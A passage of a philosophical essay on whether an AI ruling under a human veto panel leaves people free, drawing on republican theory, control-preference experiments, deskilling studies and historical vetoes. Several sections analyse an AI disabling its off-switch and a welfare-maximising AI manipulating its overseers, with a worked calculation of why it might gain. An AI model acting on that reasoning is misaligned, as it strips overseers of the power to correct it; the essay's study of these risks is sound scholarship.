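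The panel could also become a master itself, because it could threaten to halt things people depend on. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny raise a general form of this problem. If some body is strong enough to check the state, nothing seems to check that body, so it dominates everyone.

Pettit replies that the people as a whole can check a government without being able to turn on an individual, because they act together only in a few set ways, such as voting. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly avoid collisions but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. This reply works much less well for a panel of 100 people who can meet, discuss a target and agree what to do. Pettit's lifeguards are a closer comparison. They have set plans for rescuing swimmers from a current or sharp rocks, but they would dominate the beach if they had unlimited power to decide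 who was fit to swim. The rule that the panel may act only against mistakes limits it in a similar way, provided someone outside the panel can enforce the rule.

Republicans have a reason to spread the power to correct even if doing so catches no more errors. Pettit would object to replacing the panel with a single unelected engineer, however good the results, because everyone else would live at the engineer's mercy. Republican freedom is therefore a reason not to concentrate power in a few people, but a much weaker reason not to narrow the range of decisions humans control. An AI could do nearly all of the governing if everyone shared equally in an effective power to contest its decisions.

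### A veto that works by the AI's leave

Everything so far assumes that the switch really works. If the AI could disable it at any time but is too benevolent to do so, people depend on the AI's goodwill for their veto, just as the employee depends on the boss's.

Pettit distinguishes having a power from possibly acquiring one. An agent that can already interfere with people dominates them even if it never does so. If an agent merely might gain that ability later, it does not dominate them yet, though they should worry in proportion to how likely that is. If the switch cuts the electricity to the AI's computers and the AI cannot prevent this, the possibility that it will learn how to in ten years is only a risk of domination. Pettit adds that agents must know about a power to have it. An AI would therefore begin to dominate people on the day it discovered a way round the switch, even if its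 behaviour did not change.

Many corrigible systems would fail this test, since a system disposed to accept correction might still have the means to resist it. Sparrow would ask whether the AI was really unable to resist, and Luck's point about agency suggests how it might be. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents. If training could make resistance equally unthinkable for an AI, people might not depend on its whims. But they would need a way to distinguish such an AI from one that merely hadn't wanted to resist so far.

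Demanding perfect security would be unfair, because human constitutions also depend on cooperation. A defeated president leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would not obey an order to keep them there. Pettit asks only for enough protection to remove good reasons for fear and deference, and allows that social norms can provide some of it. But an army consists of many people with different loyalties, some of whom would probably refuse such an order, while a million copies of one AI model might all refuse or all obey.

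### A veto that nobody uses

People can also lose the ability to use a switch that still works. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that this could happen under an AI that sincerely aims to promote human welfare. If such an AI thinks its goal is settled and expects its overseers to correct none of its errors, it will see their interventions as having only downsides. Killing people would defeat its purpose, but influencing the few who hold the veto might not.

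Suppose the AI adds up everyone's welfare, with each person scoring between 0 and 1, and that manipulating a panel member wipes out that member's entire score. Manipulating all 100 members lowers the total by at most 100 units. If the AI expects that a passive panel would let it raise the welfare of eight billion people by one millionth of a unit each, it expects to gain 8,000 units, far more than it loses. Clark's fuller calculation includes the resources the attempt would use and the danger of provoking the overseers, either of which could outweigh the gain. The argument also fails if the AI expects its overseers to catch real mistakes. And if its goal counts living under unaccountable power as a harm to everyone governed, manipulation harms eight billion people instead of 100.

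Clark uses Pettit's idea of freedom to distinguish trust from capture. If panel members see clearly what the AI is doing and decide not to intervene, they still have their veto. If they do nothing because the AI has distorted their information or made it hard for them to coordinate, the veto survives only in form. The two can look the same from outside, and even the panel may not know which has happened. (Clark also notes that a veto people can use at any time, for any reason, is itself an arbitrary power over the AI. If the AI's freedom mattered, republicans would have to object to the switch as well.)

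An honest AI might produce a similar result if people could not follow what it was doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with far less authority than the AI in the veto example. It has one limited task, such as checking compliance with a treaty, while humans govern everything else, can suspend it, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost still finds that it dominates people, because a formal right to override it is worth little if they cannot use it in practice.

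Rost draws a comparison with central banks. Legislators often know less about monetary policy than the bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and change its mandate. When a human institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforms that provide this kind of oversight. If the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, it is unclear what they should reform. Rost thinks the idea of contesting a ruler far more capable than oneself needs new theory.

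Rost also gives an example of a challenge that was not binding. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed European Union regulation on the right to collective action. Their objection obliged the European Commission to review the proposal but not to drop it. The Commission did withdraw it, but gave lack of support among the member governments as its reason and did not concede that the parliaments were right. A panel that could only ask an AI to reconsider would be in much the same position as those parliaments.

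Rost anticipates the complaint that the result is built in, since theories that require citizens to understand their rulers will always rule out a ruler no citizen can understand. Part of Rost's answer is that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This answer helps, but the argument is still strongest where people cannot judge an AI's results as well as its reasoning. Residents do not have to follow an AI's reasoning to notice that the buses have stopped, and they could contest that quite effectively. They would struggle much more to contest a decision whose effects took 50 years to appear.

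### Who is behind the AI?

Someone has to decide which values an AI follows, and the people subject to it may not share those values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether those affected should decide, even if experts would choose equally well. Their main example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. They argue that if this is coercion, the people who chose the assistant's values are coercing the user, and the AI is only their instrument.

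Supporters of democratic control on these grounds would have to show that an AI's values can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that experts could not avoid or justify it some other way. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four. For example, the rules of a fair vote rest on values that some people reject. But if the argument succeeded, the sufficiency claim would be false, because people would have a claim to help choose an AI's values even when the experts' choice contained no mistakes.

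They also point out that a user who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the shop, isn't being coerced, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers. Experts could therefore avoid coercion by keeping several AIs with different values available. In the veto example, a single AI runs production, so people who dislike its values have no other supplier. Several competing AIs might do more for their freedom than a larger panel, although some decisions, such as where a road goes, have to be the same for everyone.

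In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that much political thought rests on a claim not to stand below anyone else in a social hierarchy. On this view, having a master is objectionable because the master is one's superior. A person can be inferior to another by having less power, authority or undeserved regard, though Kolodny thinks this matters less when the inequality is brief, limited or easy to escape.

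Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, describes the claim as one against inferiority to "another natural individual", so on this view an AI ruler may not count as a superior. Pettit reports that Kolodny thinks ranking a person below a collective body such as a state is a kind of category mistake, and that such comparisons make little sense for artificial persons either. Replacing ministers, judges and bosses with an AI could even reduce the number of people who stand above others. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but finds inferiority to another person more clearly so.

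Pettit agrees that people cannot be inferior to a state, but replies that those in servitude complain mainly of being vulnerable to someone's power. An artificial agent can have that power as easily as a human. Pettit illustrates this with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. It would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed towards Nora, and perhaps to regret his power over her, if inferiority were the whole problem, but if the problem is domination, Nora needs the law to take that power away.

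Humans may not be the only possible superiors. Kolodny traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals. An AI that talked to people, judged their work and received their thanks for leaving them alone might arouse the same dislike. Those who call its subjects pets are ranking them below it. Whether that ranking is a real injury or a confusion may depend on whether the AI is enough like a person to take part in a social relationship.

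Kolodny's complaint is more straightforward when particular people control the ruler. Kolodny says that the state, without its robes and badges, is "other people". If a company sets the AI's goals, the citizens may be inferior to its directors, even if they never meet them. Sparrow worries most about an AI that no human controls, whereas on Kolodny's view it may be worse to live under one that a few humans control. The panel's members could also be the citizens' superiors, though they might avoid this if they answered to the public, lived under their own decisions and gave citizens equal influence over those decisions. An engineer who alone held the switch and answered to nobody would be everyone's superior, even without ever pressing it, if people were grateful or afraid.

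## Experiments on whether people value control for its own sake

Economists and psychologists can measure how much people mind handing a decision over. But people who choose for themselves usually get better results, because they know what they like. Someone who pays to pick their own dinner may just want to avoid mushrooms. To find out whether people also value the choosing itself, an experimenter has to make the results equal no matter who chooses, or measure the difference in results and subtract its value.

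### Choosing between equally good options

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) offered each participant two lotteries. One always paid 600 points with a probability of 25% and 1,600 points otherwise. The other paid 600 points or a larger prize with equal probability, and the researchers varied that prize over ten rounds to find the amount at which the participant liked both lotteries equally. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between the two instead of leaving the choice to a stranger with no stake in it. Someone who cared only about the money should pay nothing.

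The 1,422 online participants paid an average of 67 points to choose, or about 5% of what the lottery was worth. About 54% gave up money to choose, while 27% gave up money to avoid choosing. The first group paid 14% of the lottery's value on average, and the second paid 9%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with students in a Swiss laboratory, the average was 43 points, worth about 0.22 Swiss francs.

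Some participants may have paid to keep the choice because they did not value the two lotteries quite equally, so choosing still brought them a small benefit. But Freundt and colleagues estimated that this benefit was under 1% for the participants whose earlier answers were most consistent, and those participants paid 5.6%. Participants who kept the choice also split almost evenly between the lotteries, as people would if they had no preference.

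### Betting on oneself

Most decisions that people might hand to an AI take some skill, so people may keep control of them because they think they are better at the job. In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler tried to separate this belief from a wish for control. Participants looked briefly at quiz questions that they or a partner would later answer, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then chose whether to bet on themselves or on their partner, with either bet paying $20 for a correct answer. If you give yourself a 50% chance and your partner 55%, betting on yourself costs you $1 on average.

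Based on their own estimates, participants would have earned the most by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to do it. Overconfidence cannot easily explain this, since the 56.4% figure already reflects any overconfidence in their estimates.

People may also bet on themselves because they know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, and many dislike betting on unknown odds. In an earlier version of the paper, with 108 participants, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) tested this by giving some participants much more information about their partner, including the partner's score on a practice quiz. In this group, the excess of bets on oneself almost disappeared when all bets were combined, but the average price that individuals seemed willing to pay for control went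 up. The results conflict largely because a few participants repeatedly paid to bet on their partner, which had a large effect in a group of only 26.

The method may also understate the wish for control. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that people overstate their own chances by 18% in tasks like this, because a high estimate makes it more likely that their pay will depend on their own performance. Someone who privately expected a 50% chance of success would then report 59%. If they later bet on themselves rather than on a partner they had rated at 55%, they would seem to be maximising their earnings when they were giving up expected earnings for control.

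### Keeping authority over a project

The experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) started much of this research. Participants could run a risky project themselves or let someone else run it. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) repeats the experiment and describes its design in detail.

One player, the principal, starts with the right to decide for both players. Whoever decides picks a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort makes the project more likely to succeed but uses up points. Before learning what the other player would do, the principal states the least effort they would accept from that player in return for giving up control.

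In one version, the principal's favourite project pays them 220 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails, so they can expect at most 136 points after paying for effort. The other player's favourite project pays the principal 190 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails, and the principal pays nothing for effort. A principal who cares only about their own average earnings should therefore hand over control if the other player would give that project at least a 40% chance of success, because 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136. A principal who insists on at least a 60% chance gives up as much as 18 points on average to stay in charge.

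Real principals may also dislike risk or care about the other player. To allow for this, the experimenters later asked them to price the two gambles that their answers implied, without telling them where the gambles came from. If someone valued the gamble from handing over control more than the gamble from keeping it, the difference was the extra they had demanded for giving up control. This difference averaged 27 points in Bartling and colleagues' Swiss data, and between 19 and 42 points in Ferreira and colleagues' French and Japanese groups.

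Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that the task is abstract and demanding. A participant who set the bar too high out of confusion would look like one who valued control. But random confusion would also make others set it too low, and 89% of the principals leaned towards keeping control. A misunderstanding that most of them shared could still explain this.

Freundt and colleagues found a smaller figure than either of these experiments did, and think this is because their method removes more of the other reasons for wanting control. Their result is a reason for caution about the larger figures. It is also some evidence that people value control for its own sake, since they still wanted it when choosing brought almost no benefit.

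### Does it matter who decides instead?

If people mainly want to escape another person's power, they should care much less about control when a machine would decide instead. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on 274 principals, the participants who could delegate a decision. Some could delegate it to a person and others to a simple computer program. For a third group, the program decided on behalf of a person who had no say but whose pay depended on the result.

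Principals who faced only the program still demanded about 37 extra points in France and 41 in Japan. Adding another person, as decision-maker or bystander, did not significantly increase the amount in either country. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people wanted to carry out their own decisions, rather than to be free of another person or have power over them. Arneson views the vote as a share of power over others. The finding suggests that people who want to keep a say in public decisions may care little about ruling their neighbours, although an experiment about points is weak evidence about politics.

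When Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss, however, the average payment fell by half, from 67 points to 33. Among the most consistent participants it was only 15, which could have been due to chance. People in this experiment therefore seemed to mind more when a person decided for them than when a coin did. Ferreira and colleagues mention another experiment, by Neri and Rommeswinkel, in which independence from others mattered but power over them did not.

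Another possible explanation is that people were paying to avoid randomness. A stranger's choice between two equally good lotteries is much like a coin toss, and some people dislike leaving things to chance while others enjoy it. Freundt and colleagues cannot rule this out. But a dislike of chance would apply to a real coin too, so it doesn't readily explain why people paid twice as much to avoid the stranger as to avoid the coin.

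None of these substitutes was much like a modern AI. The coin had no judgement, and the program in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment chose its level of effort at random. People might resent a capable AI as they would a person, or accept it as they would a coin. Participants also could not have expected better results from the coin, whereas the AI in the veto example governs better than people do.

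Even if everyone were relaxed about machines, an AI might still dominate them, because Pettit's eyeball test does not depend on how people feel.

### The price of one choice and the price of all of them

People who pay an average of 5% for one more choice might pay far more to avoid losing all their choices, just as water is cheap where it is plentiful even though people can't live without it. Freundt and colleagues point out that the value of an extra choice may depend on how much autonomy a person already has, and their participants still had many decisions to make outside the experiment. Defenders of the error-correction threshold therefore can't conclude from the 5% average that a capable AI could make up for people's loss of nearly all control by improving their outcomes by more than 5%.

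The same reasoning could help the threshold's defenders, because the citizens in the veto example still make private choices. If those choices satisfy most of their wish for control, the citizens may hardly miss having a say in how the sewers are run. The experiments don't show whether private choices, such as where to go on holiday, can make up for losing a vote.

Offering participants the chance to hand over the choice may also have changed how they felt, but Freundt and colleagues had no other way to observe a wish to choose. Some of those who paid might have been just as happy if someone had picked a lottery for them without making the offer. The grandchildren in the veto example would never receive such an offer, so these payments are an uncertain guide to what the grandchildren would be missing.

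The people who paid to avoid choosing would find it a burden to make every decision that an AI could make. If they are even somewhat typical, this supports Nussbaum's preference for giving people options rather than requirements.

### A little control may be enough

People often refuse to rely on an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even when it does better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to reduce this reluctance. They asked people to forecast how well American high-school students had done on a maths test and offered a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

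In the first study, with 288 people, 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A second study, with 816 people, varied how much people could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
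| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

People cared a good deal about having some control but very little about how much, and they did not use all the control they had. Those who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them relied on it. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people make adjustments made them more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again.

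This result counts against the idea that people need extensive power to be content. If a change of two percentiles is enough to persuade most of them, a modest right to overrule an AI might be enough too. The participants may have wanted to make the forecasts more accurate by correcting the model's errors, rather than to have control for its own sake, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because a change of two percentiles can't do much for a forecast that is wrong by 17.5.

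The result supports the veto example less than it seems to. Each participant adjusted forecasts that affected their own pay, whereas only 100 people in the veto example have any control over the AI. Those 100 people also can't adjust the AI's plans as the participants adjusted the forecasts. They can only stop the AI or reverse what it has done. A world in which every resident could make small changes to the plan for their own street would be a closer match to the experiment.

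The result is also slightly worrying. If people are almost as happy with very little control as with more, whoever runs an AI could keep them happy with a control that does almost nothing. For example, lifts could have buttons that residents enjoy pressing but that never change where the lift goes. Residents' satisfaction would then be weak evidence of how much power they had.

### Gaining control and losing it

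Laboratory experiments in which people pay for control don't measure how living without it affects them. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin gave some nursing home residents more control over their daily lives. Residents on one floor heard a talk about their responsibility for their own lives, chose a plant to look after and picked which night to see a film. Residents on another floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, received a plant that the nurses watered and were assigned a night for the film. The first group became happier, more alert and more active. But this was a small study of a single home, and any other difference between the two floors could have affected the result.

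Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, while others only knew the schedule in advance. Both groups did better than residents who had surprise visits or none. Those who only knew the schedule did about as well as those who set it, so the benefit may have come from having something to look forward to, which an AI could provide without giving anyone control.

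After the visits ended, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) found that the residents who had benefited from them had declined, while the others had not. This suggests that giving people something and taking it away can be worse than never giving it. But the groups were tiny, and the residents had lost a friendly visitor as well as some control over their week. If the finding does apply to control, the first generation under the AI would probably be harmed more than later generations, who would never have had control to lose.

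Letting people choose a rule can also change how well it works. In a 2010 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, people played a game in which each could gain by letting the others down. They voted on whether to introduce a penalty for this, and a computer sometimes ignored the vote and decided at random. The penalty increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. Groups that vote for a penalty may be more cooperative to begin with, so the researchers used the random decisions to compare people who had voted the same way. Ferreira and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that choosing can itself increase cooperation.

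People might therefore obey the same traffic rules less if an AI wrote them than if the residents did. That would be a practical reason to let residents vote, even for someone who sees no value in self-rule. The AI could respond by enforcing the rules better, but the extra policing would be a drawback of the handover.

### Asking people about the experience machine

Nozick expected readers to refuse his experience machine, and most people do when researchers ask them. Some of this may be status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their life so far had taken place inside a machine, and to say whether they would leave it for their real life. They were roughly evenly divided when he said nothing about what that life was like, but most chose to stay when the scenario made them prisoners in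 a maximum-security jail.

If contact with reality outweighed everything else, far more of them should have chosen to leave. But many did want to leave, so the reversal weakens Nozick's conclusion without overturning it. Prison is also a poor test of whether reality matters at all, since someone can value reality and still be unwilling to live in a cell for it.

Dan Weijers (2014) tried to reduce the bias by asking people to decide for a stranger who had already spent about half their life in such a machine. Far fewer people rejected the machine than in Nozick's original case, where they decide for themselves. But deciding for a stranger may introduce a different bias, because people might take fewer risks with a stranger's happiness or care less about a stranger's achievements.

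Similar doubts apply to intuitions about the veto example. Readers who dislike the arrangement live in societies where humans govern, and may prefer what they know. One could ask them to imagine that AI has always run their town and that they have been offered control, which would mean slightly longer journeys and two more road deaths a year. If many people who now object to the AI would decline, their objection may come largely from habit, but it would be harder to dismiss if they would accept.

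### From wanting control to its being good

An instrumentalist can accept all of these findings. People enjoy having control, some will pay for it, and losing it may make them unhappy or ill, but all of this can count as welfare. Wanting something for its own sake does not show that it is good for its own sake, since people have also wanted revenge for its own sake. Similarly, the 27% who paid to avoid choosing have not shown that agency is worthless.

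A defender of agency might reply that the participants were paying to be the ones who chose, not for a pleasant feeling, and that a convincing illusion of choosing would not have given them what they wanted. This may be true, but nobody in these experiments had to decide between a real choice and an equally enjoyable fake one. Even if they had all insisted on the real one, an instrumentalist who thinks that welfare consists in getting what one wants could count having it as part of their welfare.

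The findings are more of a problem for step 1 of the objection. If people are happier with some control, or cooperate better under rules they have chosen, human power is useful for more than correcting AI, and step 1 is false. A defender of the sufficiency claim can answer that a good enough AI would make up for the lost happiness and cooperation in other ways. But the AI would then have to offset those losses, so a welfare gain of 0.001 may no longer be enough to justify the handover.

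## Whether the power to correct outlasts other powers

Other forms of human power may help keep correction possible. People notice an AI's mistakes partly because they know the work, and others act on their complaints partly because they have money, votes or labour to withhold. A panel that had a switch and nothing else might soon be unable to use it. If so, a population that had lost nearly all its power would fall below the error-correction threshold, and the threshold would not permit near-total disempowerment, contrary to the objection.

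Like the hospital AI example, this reply casts doubt on step 2 of the objection. It also includes a causal claim, with some evidence for and against it, that skill, attention and leverage fade when people stop using them.

### Doctors who work with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and used it only on some days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well 19 doctors did without it.

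In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4%. At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 patients, so they may have missed them in about 39. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

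If AI caused the drop, experts can become a worse check on a machine within months. But Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as they would if those rates had been partly luck. The drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mostly have missed less dangerous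 growths.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with a polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
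| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after AI, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of performance may therefore be temporary. That would be reassuring for a society that gave up AI and had time to readjust, but less so for the panel in the veto example, which would have to judge the AI while the AI was running everything.

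Three months is also a short time to forget a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. If so, practice alone may not solve the problem, because these doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations unaided.

There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Doctors in both countries also kept doing colonoscopies, whereas people in the veto example would oversee work they had never done. No trial has lasted long enough to test that.

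### Officials who supervise algorithms

Many governments let officials use algorithms only if a human supervises each decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict purely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials may use their own judgement, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research gives little reason to expect any of these rules to work. For example, an official who approves everything the algorithm recommends would satisfy a ban on purely automated decisions.

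People who supervise algorithms err both by trusting them too much and by overruling them too often. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

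This evidence supports only part of the practical reply. It gives good reason to think that people can have the right to overrule a machine without being able to correct it. But the officers and judges had training, salaries and public authority, and no AI had taken over their work. If people with that much power supervise machines badly, we can't assume that the citizens in the veto example would correct AI well if they had more power.

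Other kinds of power do seem to affect whether people can complain effectively. Many of the laws Green examined let people request human review of an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use the right. Someone who can afford a lawyer or knows a journalist is more likely to get a bad decision reversed. If the panel depended on complaints to find the AI's mistakes, it would probably miss many that affected people without money or contacts.

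### People who talk to chatbots

People have to recognise a mistake before they can complain about it. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured how often conversations with an AI might distort what users believe, value or do. The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had one Claude model filter out irrelevant conversations and another rate the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one step of a human's, a fairly lenient standard on a scale with only four steps.

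| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| A severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

The model found at least a moderate risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, because a user who regrets taking the AI's advice may never return to say so.

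These low rates give little support to the idea that using AI quickly destroys people's judgement. The researchers also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost little if they have satellite navigation. The practical reply would need evidence that people are losing the skills they need to correct AI, and the study didn't test for that.

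Its findings about users' ratings bear more directly on correction. Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and AI companies can use such ratings to improve their models. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when there was at least a moderate risk of distortion. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Where they had acted against their own values, which they often regretted, their ratings were lower than usual. The ratings therefore helped to identify mistakes that users recognised, but rewarded some that they didn't. Voters might likewise re-elect a panel that never intervened because they were pleased with an AI that was misleading them. (Adaptive preferences could have a similar effect over generations.)

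The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why. The cause may have been a change in the AI, in who chose to leave ratings, or in what those people were willing to tell a chatbot.

### Heads of state with little but a veto

Some real offices resemble the panel. Several European monarchs lost the power to govern but kept the right to refuse new laws. In Britain, a bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law. According to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, Queen Anne was the last to refuse it, in 1708, when she blocked a bill about the militia in Scotland. Even she was following her ministers' advice. A French invasion fleet was on its way to Scotland, and the ministers feared the militia would be disloyal. The UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* page calls assent a formality.

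More recently, two monarchs tried to refuse laws that their parliaments wanted. In 1990, King Baudouin of Belgium would not sign a law allowing abortion. With his agreement, the government declared him unable to reign and signed the law without him, and parliament restored him within two days. In December 2008, Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said he would not approve a law allowing euthanasia. Parliament then changed the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval.

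In Australia, by contrast, a power that nobody had used since the country's federation in 1901 worked at the first attempt. The governor-general, who represents the monarch, can dismiss the prime minister. In November 1975, after the Senate had held up the government's budget for weeks, Governor-General Sir John Kerr dismissed Prime Minister Gough Whitlam. Kerr made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, caretaker prime minister, and Fraser won an election the next month. Australians still argue about whether Kerr was right.

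The Prince of Liechtenstein also kept his veto. In 2011, Hereditary Prince Alois, who carries out the prince's duties, said he would block legal abortion even if voters approved it. The following year, 76% of voters rejected a proposal to stop the prince from vetoing the results of referendums. The princely family owns a large bank and does not need the state's money. In an earlier dispute over the constitution, Prince Hans-Adam II had threatened to move to Austria if he lost, and his wealth made the threat more serious. This fits the idea that a veto lasts longer when its holder has other kinds of power. But the voters may have liked the arrangement, and the Belgian and Luxembourg royal families weren't poor either.

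The president of Iceland is closer to the panel, because the president is elected and has few other powers in practice. The president can send a law to a referendum by refusing to sign it. No president used this power from 1944, when Iceland became a republic, until Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson did in 2004. He used it again in 2010 and 2011 against plans to repay Britain and the Netherlands for the losses of a failed Icelandic bank, and voters rejected the plans both times.

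Six famous cases can't show how often such powers survive, and each has several possible explanations. For example, British monarchs may have stopped refusing bills because they came to think that elected politicians should decide, not because they had grown too weak to refuse. But Australia and Iceland are evidence against the claim that a veto always weakens when its holder has little other power, and Belgium and Luxembourg are evidence that a legal right to refuse may not be enough.

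It is also debatable whether correction failed in Belgium and Luxembourg. Elected parliaments wanted those laws, so one could say they corrected their monarchs. Their method should worry the panel, because the people who ran the state could declare the holder of the veto unfit or rewrite the rules, and in the veto example the AI runs the administration and the law.

Kerr also needed other people's cooperation. Officials accepted the new prime minister, and Whitlam fought the election instead of trying to stay in office. Fraser also had a party that was ready to govern. A panel that dismissed its AI might have no opposition to call on and no officials to carry out its orders.

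### States that do not need their people

Governments have reasons besides the law to respect their citizens' votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that one of the most important is that states need workers to tax, officials to carry out policy, and soldiers and police who will obey orders. Even a dictator can't mistreat the population too badly if the army comes from the same families. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers.

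AI could remove much of this dependence without anyone intending to take power from the public. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, the government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies. A general strike is a serious threat when workers' pay makes up about 60% of the economy, as it has in the United States for over a century, but the government could wait for the strike to end if that share were 1%. If machines did most of the policing, fewer officers would be in a position to refuse an unjust order. Elections and oversight boards might continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that it would be hard to use them to control the systems that carried out policy.

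Losses in one area could also make losses in another harder to resist. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that had grown rich by replacing them could spend money on lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the essay, also worked on *Who's in Charge?*, which suggests how the process might begin. Before people compete with independent AIs, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. Teams of people and AIs could win because they are faster, even if the people in them increasingly act on values that aren't really their own. Humans would then still hold the important jobs, but that would be weaker evidence that humans are in control.

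One difficulty for this argument is that people who do no paid work can have great political influence. In many democracies, governments work hard to please pensioners because so many of them vote. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, including their own children. Nobody knows whether votes would have as much influence in a country that needed no one's work.

Countries rich in oil offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that such governments can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces. But countries may depend on oil because they were already badly governed and had developed few other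 industries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

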